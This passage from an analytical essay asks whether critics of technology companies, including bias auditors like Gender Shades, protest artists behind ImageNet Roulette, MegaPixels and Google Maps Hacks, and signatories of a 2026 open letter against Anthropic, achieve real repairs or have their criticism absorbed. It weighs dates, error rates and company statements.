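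Such a driver would find little comfort in hearing that his problem distracts from larger questions, because he needs to earn money this week. Leaving the software as it is would keep him out of work without sparing him from surveillance, since the company already requires him to submit his face. If critics refuse to ask for a repair because it would strengthen the system, the harm from that strategy falls on him and usually not on them.

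This is the best answer to the essay, but it doesn't show that retraining is the only remedy. The driver needs access to work. Uber could give it to him by having a person check his documents whenever the software fails, or by dropping the face check, and neither would make him easier for machines to read. The practical advantage of retraining is that Uber might agree to it, because the company wants to keep the check. A campaign could therefore demand human review immediately while continuing to argue about the check itself.

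Measurements of bias can also help people who want a system withdrawn. A legislator who proposes a ban has to show that somebody is being harmed, and a large difference in error rates between Black and white people is easier to present than a general dislike of surveillance. The difference also connects the product to discrimination, which many legal systems already prohibit. In 2020 several large companies stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to police after researchers had published such measurements, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the research was the reason.

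Ochigame's article has evidence for both sides. San Francisco and several other American cities banned government use of facial recognition in 2019, a year after Gender Shades. In those cities at least, the debate over bias hadn't stopped people from asking whether officials should have the technology. But Ochigame also reports that Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require companies to test their systems for accuracy and fairness, much as Powles and Nissenbaum would have predicted.

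Bias is still a risky argument for a ban, because the manufacturer can retrain its scanner and ask the city to lift it. Campaigners can protect themselves by stating from the start that they object to the log as well as the lockouts. Powles and Nissenbaum's argument is most useful as a reason for critics to put their larger objection on record early, but it is not a good reason to stop measuring errors.

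### A company that warns about its own technology

A dispute in November 2026 raised a similar problem about a much larger danger. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published an open letter against it, signed by prominent figures. The letter concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

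*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. It says the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, yet uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

The unusual coalition included AI safety researchers, AI ethicists and "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, according to Constantin (2026) in *'Not a safe AI company'*. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so this is the organiser's own count. The complaint has wide appeal, since so many people who disagree about most things signed it, but many of them have no special knowledge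 of how Anthropic works.

The letter combines two different accusations. The first, that Anthropic warns of a danger and builds the technology anyway, describes something like a strategic concession, because the warning can be sincere. The second, about branding and weakened pledges, describes something much closer to ethics washing. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety itself stressed a disconnect between the company's public image and its conduct.

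The evidence for a weakened pledge is fairly concrete, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. Constantin reports the Center's accusation that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models. Comparing the two versions of that policy can't show whether the new one makes the models more dangerous.

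The lobbying charge is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses Anthropic's leaked draft of a bill, a variation on another proposal called the Frontier Act. He found the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. That is a serious criticism, but a company that only wanted to escape regulation would have had little reason to strengthen any part of the bill.

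Anthropic's defence appeared ten days after the letter, in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an article about the company's safety critics in general. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. The spokesperson added that Anthropic remained true to its original vision.

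The comparison with bias works best for the race to the top. Powles and Nissenbaum said that companies make AI seem inevitable and then offer to manage its faults, and the race to the top makes most sense if someone will build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. If all the companies could stop, an agreement to stop would be more valuable than a careful competitor. One signatory, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026), attacks this reasoning in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He describes it as the excuse that AI companies can't stop the train but can race more safely than the competition. He isn't sure what is right in such a situation, but he thinks that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

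Another resemblance is that the warning evidently did not stop the shares from selling. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, the company still raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. The warning is weak evidence of strategy, though, because companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose serious risks whether or not it helps them.

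The analogy fails in other respects. A company that admits to bias concedes a limited fault and draws attention away from a larger question. Anthropic warns that its product might help to end humanity, and that warning is unlikely to make the problem look small. It could still benefit Anthropic by making its work seem uniquely important, but that is a different mechanism from the one in the essay.

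Some critics think instead that worrying about future catastrophes distracts from present harm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic's policies have always focused too much on them and too little on harm from existing chatbots. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she also describes the company as dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Powles would probably sympathise with Khlaaf about the catastrophes. In her 2018 talk, Powles listed superintelligence among the diversions and said that people with the luxury to worry about it had already discussed it more than enough. So the Center for AI Safety, whose letter is about that subject, can't simply adopt Powles's argument.

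The two kinds of danger also differ in how easily researchers can measure them. Researchers can photograph 1,000 people and count how often a scanner fails, but they can't run a self-improving AI 1,000 times to count how often it escapes control. Instead, evaluators mostly grade companies' precautions. In one such assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Anthropic came first among nine companies and led in five of six categories, but its overall grade was only C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The institute's chair and its president both signed the letter against Anthropic, which is consistent with the ranking because, as Mowshowitz says, a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

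Anthropic's worry about dangerous AI came from its founders and early employees, not from people protesting against the company. According to Nolan, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. It had a safety team before it had a product, and many early employees came from the AI safety movement. If this is recuperation, the critics carried it out themselves by starting a company. They resemble Boltanski and Chiapello's managers who believed in the artistic critique more than they resemble a firm responding to an embarrassing film.

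The signatories ask the public to reject Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but they don't name a policy the company could adopt in reply, so it is hard to say what would satisfy them. More than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the share sale did make a specific demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Anthropic could make its models much safer and still not meet that demand, just as the scanner company could open the door for every tenant and still keep the log.

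## Case reports: four artworks and what changed afterwards

Lovink and Rossiter thought that companies profit from what their critics discover, but they gave no example. This section looks for one in four well-known artworks. Two dealt with commercial products, Google Maps and Facebook, and two with collections of photographs for training software, one from university researchers and one from Microsoft.

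### Google Maps Hacks

In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a red handcart holding 99 phones along quiet streets while Google Maps showed a traffic jam around him. Google Maps judges traffic partly from phones on the road. When many phones move slowly along one street, it turns the street orange or red and sends drivers another way. According to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, each phone had its own SIM card and was running Maps navigation, and Weckert took the cart past Google's Berlin office.

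The trick worked only while the phones kept moving, and Weckert often had to drag them up and down the same street before the map changed. When another vehicle using Maps drove past, the map showed the street as normal again. So Google's software could already correct the error when it had real traffic to compare with, and the trick worked best on an empty road.

Weckert had the idea at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where Google Maps showed a huge jam but he couldn't see any cars. In Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), he describes spending more than a year borrowing and renting phones to have enough for one day. He wanted to show that small, simple hacks can break down complex systems. He doesn't seem to have asked Google to do anything, so there is no demand to compare with its response.

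In response, a Google spokesperson told 9to5Google on 3 February that the company loved creative uses of Maps, "whether via car or cart or camel", because they help it "make maps work better over time". The spokesperson said Maps could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, including India, Indonesia and Egypt, but that Google hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon".

This is almost word for word the thanks that Lovink and Rossiter imagined a company giving to artists and game modders. But the statement shows only that Google claimed to benefit. The spokesperson didn't name any change that the handcart had led to, and Google had launched the motorcycle feature before it commented on the video. Google evidently didn't close the loophole at once, because by 22 February, Android Authority reported, other people had repeated the trick, in one case with as few as 20 phones.

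One hint that Google meant to improve Maps comes from Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*, the page for an award that Weckert won. It mentions a reply in which Google told him it was working on distinguishing different vehicles, including handcarts. As of the February interview, however, Google had not contacted him directly. The company may have written to him later, or the festival may have mistaken the joke about wagons for a promise. Even if Google did plan to improve Maps, somebody would have to repeat the walk on an empty street and find that 99 phones no longer turned it red to show that it had.

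Such a change would be hardening because it would defeat the artist's method. It would also be a repair, since drivers would get a more accurate map, and it would probably hurt no one.

Weckert never revealed the date of the walk, to make it harder for Google to identify the data and retaliate against the accounts his friends had lent him. This also deprived Google's engineers of a recording they could have labelled as 99 phones in a cart. That probably didn't hinder them much, since the video shows how the trick works and they could have repeated it with their own phones.

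*Google Maps Borders*, another of Weckert's works, compared how Google drew disputed borders for users in different countries. This one did stop working, after Google changed the interface that outside programs use to get map data. The interviewer noted that the change was possibly unrelated to the work. Companies often change these interfaces, so a critical work can break without anyone at the company having thought about it.

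### ImageNet Roulette

In the case of *ImageNet Roulette*, a large removal undoubtedly took place, but it is disputed whether Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's artwork contributed to it.

Visitors to the website uploaded a photograph, and the software looked for a face and gave it a label. Crawford and Paglen explain in *Excavating AI* that they had trained the model only on ImageNet's "person" categories, which included "failure", "loser", "kleptomaniac" and many racist and misogynistic terms. The labels came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that Princeton began in the 1980s, and ImageNet's makers had paid online workers to match pictures to them. The site went viral in September 2019. Barber (2019) reported in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* that it had called him a nobody and given other users racial labels.

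In the same week, on 17 September, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 images. Ruiz (2019) reported this in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, whose headline placed the removal "after art project reveals its racist bias". Hyperallergic's *600,000 Images Removed from AI Database After Art Project Exposes Racist Bias* gave the same order of events. The team gave a different chronology in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a statement on ImageNet's website, and in later notices there. The table combines this chronology with the artists' dates.

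| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The team builds ImageNet and drops the categories that WordNet marks as offensive, but misses many others |
| 1 September 2018 | The team starts a publicly funded project to find and correct unfairness in the person categories |
| January 2019 | The team disables downloads of everything except the 1,000 categories in its annual competition |
| August 2019 | The team submits its paper for peer review |
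| 12 September 2019 | *Training Humans* opens in Milan |
| 17 September 2019 | The team announces the removal |
| 27 September 2019 | The last day of *ImageNet Roulette* online |
| 11 March 2021 | ImageNet announces that its website now offers a version without the removed categories |

When the newspapers credited the artwork, the images had already been unavailable for download from ImageNet's website for eight months, and the team had finished a paper on the subject. Grba is right to call the causal claim conjectural.

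Grba also makes a mistake when he writes that people credited the artwork with the removal of 600,000 offensive "synsets", the groups of synonyms that serve as ImageNet's categories. The 600,000 were images. ImageNet has only about 22,000 categories, of which 2,832 describe people. Twelve graduate students reviewed those 2,832 for Yang and colleagues and marked 1,593 as unsafe. According to Ruiz, 438 of them were offensive in any context and 1,155 in some contexts. The 1,593 unsafe categories contained 600,040 images.

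The artwork could still have affected the timing of the announcement. The team could have waited for the result on a paper it had under review, but it published a summary five days after the exhibition opened and wrote that its members had "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" the work alone. That reads like an attempt to stop anyone else from getting the credit. The publicity doesn't seem to have sped up the work itself. In October 2019 the team hoped to release its first updates by the end of that year, but the team announced the cleaned version of the full dataset about 14 months after that (ImageNet, 2021).

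Neither side of the dispute seems to have noticed that Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, a member of the ImageNet team, among the people who helped with their essay through feedback, technical help or conversations. The two groups were therefore in contact before the essay appeared, though the acknowledgement doesn't give a date. Russakovsky might have told Crawford and Paglen about problems that the team had already found. But they had been studying training images for two years by then, so they might also have influenced the team privately, which would not be evidence that the artwork did.

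The artists had not asked for the removal. They argue in their essay that there is no easy technical fix, and they list "deleting offensive terms" among those that won't work. They consider sorting people into categories by appearance political, however polite the labels are. When the team announced the removal, the artists applauded it as a first step and said that *ImageNet Roulette* had achieved its aims by starting a public conversation. The work now exists only as a gallery installation.

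Paglen himself criticised the first stage of the removal process that newspapers credited to him. He told Barber he was surprised that so much of a historically important database had disappeared in January "without anybody saying anything". He said copies were probably still on servers and home computers, so taking down the official one mainly made its biases harder to study.

ImageNet is an academic dataset, so its makers had no sales to protect, but companies use it. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked which version of ImageNet each of 65 image-recognition models in a popular software library was trained on. Only one model used the cleaned version. Thirty-two used Google's own copy of the old dataset, and six used Microsoft's copy, which still had the categories that the ImageNet team removed.

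Many of those models were older than the cleaned version, so it is fairer to count only models trained after its release. That figure is one in 20, which is still very low. Luccioni and Crawford also found that 25,593 images from the removed categories remained in the cleaned version because they were also filed under a second label. Crawford co-created the artwork and has an interest in showing that the repair fell short, but the library is public and anyone can repeat the count.

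These figures don't measure how much harm the old labels did. The ImageNet team told Barber that researchers rarely used the person images. Most work relied on the 1,000 competition categories, and only three of those were people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. Developers who use the full dataset usually do so to train a model on images in general before training it for another task, so a model that learned from the category "loser" may never apply that label to anyone.

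### Faces without consent

Crawford and Paglen's essay also describes IBM, a better example than ImageNet of a company absorbing its critics. Critics had shown that IBM's face software often failed on people with darker skin, and IBM promised more representative data. It then published *Diversity in Faces*, a set of almost a million Flickr photos with measurements of skin colour, facial symmetry and skull shape. Many of the people in the photos didn't know that IBM was using their pictures. Crawford and Paglen thought the dataset would simply make surveillance more efficient, which is the outcome Powles and Nissenbaum warned about.

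The artists' own exhibition, *Training Humans*, had a similar problem. Michael Lyons helped create JAFFE, a set of photographs from the 1990s of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. The women had agreed to non-commercial scientific use. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) accuses Crawford and Paglen of exhibiting the pictures without asking the women and against the dataset's terms. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) puts the number of JAFFE images in the exhibition at more than a hundred.

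The Fondazione Prada, which hosted the show, told Lyons that this was non-commercial scientific research. He replied that it had sold tickets and a catalogue, and that some of the pictures had gone to a Prada event at Maxim's restaurant in Paris. Visitors and press photographers then spread the faces online. Getty Images offered for sale a photograph that clearly showed one of the women, who by then had a public career. She was shocked when Lyons told her, and he needed several emails and intercontinental phone calls to get the photograph taken down.

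Crawford had said in an interview that anyone who recognised their own face in the exhibition could have it removed. Lyons compared this to a promise IBM had made about *Diversity in Faces*, and argued that consent means nothing unless people give it beforehand. He acknowledges that he is defending his own dataset, JAFFE, but a journal later accepted part of his case. He had complained that the artists described JAFFE as training data for machines, when he and his colleagues had made it to study how people perceive expressions. *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021) records that the editor of *AI & Society* deleted a figure because of copyright and consent concerns, and also deleted a sentence about JAFFE's purpose.

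ImageNet's labels are still offensive, but the artists' position on consent is weaker because they treated the women in JAFFE much as they accused dataset makers of treating everyone else. Grba also finds their work with a fashion house dubious, given that industry's environmental and labour record.

### MegaPixels and Microsoft's ten million faces

Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher in Berlin, designed CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair meant to confuse face detectors. He then worked with Jules LaPlace on MegaPixels, a website that documented dozens of image datasets and traced who was using them. They collected the research papers that cited a dataset, checked that the researchers had used it, and put the institutions on a map. The site later became Exposing.ai.

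Their best-known target was MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset that Microsoft researchers published in 2016. It contained about ten million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the internet. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) shows that Microsoft used "celebrity" loosely, since 798 of these people were journalists. Microsoft also distributed a list of a million names, including 900,000 without pictures, so that other researchers could find the missing pictures. The people on these lists included the surveillance scholar Shoshana Zuboff, the film-maker Laura Poitras and Trevor Paglen.

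Microsoft allowed the dataset to be used only for non-commercial research. But Harvey found papers from IBM, Hitachi and the Chinese surveillance company SenseTime that used it, and one that Microsoft researchers wrote with colleagues at a Chinese military university. In April 2019 the Financial Times published an article based on his findings. Microsoft then took the dataset down without an announcement. Harvey's page dates the removal to April in one place and May in another.

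The newspaper reported the removal in June. The Irish Times reprinted that report as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. In it, Microsoft said that an employee who had since left had run the site for academic purposes, and that "the research challenge is over". Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suggested another explanation, that Microsoft's lawyers were worried about European data protection law. Microsoft said it wasn't aware of any such problem.

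None of these explains the timing very well. The last Microsoft contest that Harvey describes took place in 2017, and the European law had applied since the year before the takedown, yet according to the Financial Times the dataset came down within days of its article. Duke University and Stanford also withdrew datasets that Harvey had documented. It seems unlikely that all three independently lost interest that spring. Veale may be right about the lawyers, but the publicity probably made them look. Of the four works, MegaPixels is the most likely to have caused the response that followed it.

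It is less clear whether the removal gave Harvey what he wanted. His main complaint was that Microsoft had done nothing to stop the faces from spreading, and withdrawing the original did not stop the copies from circulating. "You can't make a data set disappear," he told the Financial Times. He thought the removal had even freed the copies from whatever rules Microsoft had attached to them.

Events soon supported him. By 10 June somebody had put the files on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, and people had downloaded them 44 times. That October the organizers of a face-recognition contest at a major conference offered cropped faces from the dataset to anyone who wanted them, and Huawei provided $5,000 in prize money. In November, researchers at Microsoft itself posted a paper for which they had used the dataset, and released a smaller version of the dataset. They may have trained their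 model before the takedown, but their decision to distribute the faces again is harder to explain.

Other researchers have since tried to measure the spread:

- Peng and colleagues studied three withdrawn datasets, including Microsoft's. As *Multimodal datasets* (2021) summarises their results, published papers had used the three hundreds of times in the months after the withdrawals.
- *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists new collections that researchers had built from MS-Celeb-1M in order to test whether face recognition treats racial groups equally. People trying to reduce bias were thus relying on faces that Microsoft had withdrawn.
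- *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) points the other way. An earlier study had found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M, but in December 2022 a new search turned up only four.

The last result may mean that use was finally dying out, or that the second search was less thorough. The second search began on GitHub itself, turned up no working system that used any of the withdrawn datasets, and then moved to Google. Either way, a count of public projects misses companies that keep their code private.

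*Multimodal datasets* also argues that withdrawal is often a step backwards, since it does little about the underlying problems and makes a dataset harder for critics to inspect. Crawford and Paglen had the same worry about ImageNet. For the dataset it examines, *Multimodal datasets* recommends a stricter licence instead. But MS-Celeb-1M already had a restrictive licence, and companies used the dataset anyway. Neither remedy does much for people whose faces are in a dataset once copies have been distributed.

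### Facebook Demetricator

Ben Grosser's *Facebook Demetricator* is older and isn't about AI, but it is a useful precedent because a company later adopted something that looked very much like it. Grosser, an art professor at the University of Illinois, made the work in 2012. It is a browser add-on that hides the numbers everywhere on Facebook. In Grosser's examples, "23,413 people like this" becomes "people like this", and "8 mutual friends" becomes "mutual friends". Users can switch the numbers back on, so they can find out how much the counts affect them. The add-on needs no cooperation from Facebook.

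Seven years later Instagram, which Facebook owned, began testing hiding the number of likes on other people's posts, first in Canada and then, from July 2019, in six more countries. Facebook started a similar test in Australia in September. According to *Are you ‘frenvious’ on Instagram?* (Abril, 2021), the company began a test in April 2021 that let users choose whether to hide the counts, and on 26 May it gave everyone on both services that choice.

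Some people saw Grosser's influence in this. University of Illinois' *Ben Grosser Featured in OneZero* (2019) promoted an article about how his work had led Instagram and Twitter to experiment with his ideas. A German newspaper, which Grosser quotes on his website, wrote that Instagram's explanation of the test sounded much like his own. The resemblance is real, but Grosser's employer has a reason to point it out, and people who notice the same problem can describe it in similar words. An email from an Instagram designer who had tried the add-on would be better evidence of his influence.

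Instagram also had other reasons to act. Ortutay (2019), in *Instagram Is Testing a Change That Could Benefit Your Mental Health*, reported that the company was responding to criticism that like counts made people feel bad when they compared themselves with others. That criticism came from many sources in 2019, and a seven-year gap makes it hard to give one artwork much credit. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said he wanted to "depressurize" the service, especially for young people.

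Instagram (2021) announced that some people had found hiding like counts beneficial, while others had found it annoying because they used the counts to see what was popular. According to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*, two years of testing had found that removing likes didn't meaningfully take the pressure off young people or anyone else. Instagram therefore kept like counts visible unless a user chose to hide them.

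This conclusion comes from the company's own account of its tests, and it is little evidence for or against Grosser's idea because Instagram tested a much weaker version. In the 2019 tests, people could still see how many likes their own posts had received. A teenager who worried about getting fewer likes than her friends no longer saw their numbers but could still check her own. *Facebook Demetricator* hides both, along with every other count on the page.

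Grosser dismissed the whole episode as publicity in *Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, published on the website of Lovink's research institute in Amsterdam. Hundreds of millions of people did gain a new setting, so he was wrong if he meant that nothing had changed. His subtitle suggests a better argument, that Instagram hoped people would forget about social media's other metrics. That would make the setting a strategic concession of the type that Powles and Nissenbaum described.

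Instagram's default setting supports Grosser's argument. His add-on hides the numbers unless the user chooses to see them. Instagram shows them by default, so someone who never opens the settings menu sees the same like counts as before.

### What famous cases leave out

Lovink and Rossiter give no example of a company that profited from an artist's discovery, and none of these works provides one. Google may have profited, but nobody has shown that it did. MegaPixels is a counterexample to the strongest version of their argument, because Microsoft gave something up and Harvey had not improved anything for the company.

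However, neither MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft gave up, nor ImageNet brought in money from sales, and researchers and companies already had copies by the time the owners restricted them. The two commercial products stayed on the market, and Instagram kept its like counts on by default. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what we would expect if institutions concede more readily when they have less to lose.

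Works like these can't give a reliable success rate, because a response from a famous company helps make an artwork famous. Suppose artists make 200 critical works and companies respond to 20 of them, or 10%. Journalists write about 16 of those 20, because the response gives them a story, but about only 18 of the other 180. Anyone who relies on the press will know of 34 works, 16 of which got a response, so the response rate will look like 47% instead of 10%.

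Cases with simple explanations are also more likely to become famous. A story in which an art project forces a database to delete 600,000 racist pictures will spread more widely than one in which some academics continue a project from the year before. Real effects can also go unreported. If Google's engineers quietly fixed the handcart problem in 2021, no journalist had a reason to notice, and Weckert's work would be remembered as having changed nothing.

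A better method is to start with a list of targets and find out what happened to each. MegaPixels comes close to providing such a list. Of the dozens of datasets it documented, at least four went offline in 2019, one from Microsoft and three from universities (Duke, Stanford and the University of Colorado). A full count would also include the datasets whose owners did nothing, which rarely make the news.

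## Repeated tests: facial analysis before and after public criticism

Gender Shades provides measurements of the same products before and after the criticism, which the four artworks lacked. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis software from three companies in 2017. In 2018, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the software with the same photographs and added two companies that the first study hadn't named.

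### An audit between two artworks

The project grew out of an artwork, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. As a graduate student, Buolamwini worked on Upbeat Walls, an interactive installation in which people moved coloured patterns by moving their heads. The commercial face-analysis program that tracked their heads was so unreliable with darker skin that a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate the piece in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face, and the others kept getting her gender wrong.

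The audit then led to another artwork, the video poem *AI, Ain't I A Woman?* (Buolamwini, 2018). It shows how AI misreads pictures of famous Black women, including Serena Williams, Michelle Obama and Sojourner Truth, whose question the title repeats. *Joy Buolamwini*, a profile from the US privacy organisation EPIC, calls the poem a "spoken word visual audit" and lists the Barbican in London among the places that exhibited it. So Grba had some reason to find "artistic overtones" in Gender Shades, although he misdescribes the test by listing Adience, a collection of photographs, as one of the classifiers.

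Buolamwini posted the poem on 28 June 2018, a day after the last of the three companies released its new version, so the poem did not prompt their first repairs. The measurements below therefore concern an audit and provide only indirect evidence about protest art. An audit gives a company a number to reduce and a way to check its progress, which most artworks don't. If companies ignored even audits, artists would have little reason for hope, but a company that responds to an audit might still ignore a film.

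### What the first test found

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined gender classification software, which labels photographed faces male or female. They suspected that the usual test photographs hid the software's faults. In two collections they checked, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned.

Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which all had many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale that doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker", then split both categories by gender. The smallest of the four resulting groups was darker-skinned women, with about 271 people.

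In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company whose software is called Face++. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's misclassified 20.8% of them, Face++ 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM could still have advertised its software as 87.9% accurate, an overall figure that hid the difference. MIT News reports that two of the products were wrong more than 46% of the time for women with the darkest skin type, which is close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

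Poor photographs are unlikely to be the main cause of this. The African portraits did tend to have lower resolution and more varied poses, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, where the pictures were consistent and the parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and no one else in that group. Skin colour may not be the whole explanation either. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that the companies' training pictures might have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender.

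In the paper, which predates most of the repairs, Buolamwini and Gebru also called on companies to close the gaps and report accuracy for each group. They said accountability should also include consent and ways for people to seek redress, but did not pursue those subjects.

### Warning the companies in advance

Buolamwini and Gebru followed a procedure much like the one security researchers use when they find a security flaw in someone's software, whereas Weckert gave Google no warning of his traffic jam. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) recommend that other auditors follow a similar procedure, which they call "coordinated bias disclosure".

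The auditor documents the fault, tells the company privately and gives it time to respond before publishing. She publishes even if the company has fixed the fault, and includes its reply. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii received the Gender Shades paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times covered the study on 9 February 2018 and named the companies. Buolamwini presented the study at a conference two weeks later, along with results for IBM's updated software.

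Naming several rivals puts pressure on each, because a company that does nothing risks looking worse once another fixes its product. An artwork about one company doesn't create this competitive pressure.

Buolamwini gave the companies advance notice and returned to measure the result. This is nearly the opposite of the interventions that Lovink and Rossiter criticised, in which the artist exposes a loophole and disappears. But advance notice is also what a company would want from an unpaid tester, because it gets a list of its product's failures and can prepare a fix before its customers read about them.

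### The retest

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, which was promoting its face software to police, and Kairos, a small company whose founder had publicly responded to Gender Shades.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 points | 1.52 points |
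| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 points | 16.71 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.50% | Not tested | 22.50 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.37% | Not tested | 31.37 points |

All three companies in the original audit made real improvements to their systems. Errors on lighter-skinned men, the best-served group, stayed the same or fell slightly, so the gap didn't close because that group was treated worse. Overall errors fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

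Raji and Buolamwini's summary understates the improvement for darker-skinned women because it reports percentage-point drops as "a 17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error". IBM's error rate fell from 34.7% to 16.97%, which is a drop of 17.7 percentage points but a relative reduction of 51%. In relative terms, Face++ cut its errors by 88% and Microsoft by 93%.

Testing the same portraits twice makes the comparison fair, but companies could have tuned their products to those portraits. The Gender Shades paper invites readers to download the set, but according to Raji and Buolamwini, no outsider had received it between the two tests. Tuning was harder without the set but still possible, because the portraits came from public websites and the paper explained how to choose them. A company could assemble much the same collection, and IBM did make its own version. Raji and Buolamwini accept that a product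 might do well on their portraits of parliamentarians and worse on other faces.

### Did the audit cause the repairs?

The dates suggest that Gender Shades had some influence. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. According to AI News, IBM replied on the day Buolamwini sent her results and said its developers would deal with the problem.

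But IBM had apparently begun the work before it saw the paper. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had spent "roughly eight to nine months" on its new model. IBM therefore started in about May or June 2017, at least six months before it received the paper. The new model used a different neural network and half a million pictures with a better balance of people. Puri said it wasn't "specifically a response to her paper", although IBM had decided to address her questions and try her benchmark.

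Puri had an obvious reason to present the repair as IBM's own idea. His account is still plausible, because 66 days would have been a short time to collect half a million pictures and build a new model. Buolamwini's project had begun in 2016, so IBM's engineers could have heard about it before they could read the paper. In a statement quoted by The New York Times (2018), Microsoft likewise said that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy, but it didn't say when it had started.

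Some viewers of Buolamwini's earlier talk had blamed the physics of dark skin and cameras. According to AI News, she pointed out that the laws of physics hadn't changed between the two versions of IBM's software, and said, "What did change is they made it a priority." If she is right, the audit put pressure on IBM more than it revealed an unknown fault, which doesn't fit Lovink and Rossiter's picture of a company learning about a loophole from its critics.

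Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, seem to offer a useful comparison, because by August 2018 both did worse than all three companies it did name. This suggests that naming made a difference, but it is hardly conclusive, since the three named companies would have taken the top three places one time in ten if the five products had been ranked at random.

The larger difficulty is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so we can't tell from the 2018 figures how much either company's software had improved. If Amazon's software was wrong about 33% of darker-skinned women in 2017, it improved by less than two points by 2018, which would make the audit look very effective. But if it was wrong about 50%, no better than guessing, it improved by 18.6 points without anyone naming Amazon, slightly more than IBM's software did.

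Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about how fast Amazon and Kairos improved, yet they write that the audit reduced disparities far more in the products it targeted than in the others. That comparison goes too far, because they measured how well Amazon's and Kairos's products performed but not how much they had changed. Kairos was also an imperfect comparison because it was already paying attention to the study.

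The risk that critics chose the worst products is smaller here than in many protests. Buolamwini and Gebru picked companies mainly for their market share and for whether they offered gender classification, so they had no special reason to expect these three to improve.

The companies' public responses were a poor guide to their results. Megvii seemed the least responsive, although Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources. Yet its Face++ system made the largest improvement in percentage points. IBM answered immediately, released its update first and published principles on trust and transparency that May, but it still had by far the largest remaining gap of the three.

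### How IBM arrived at 3.46%

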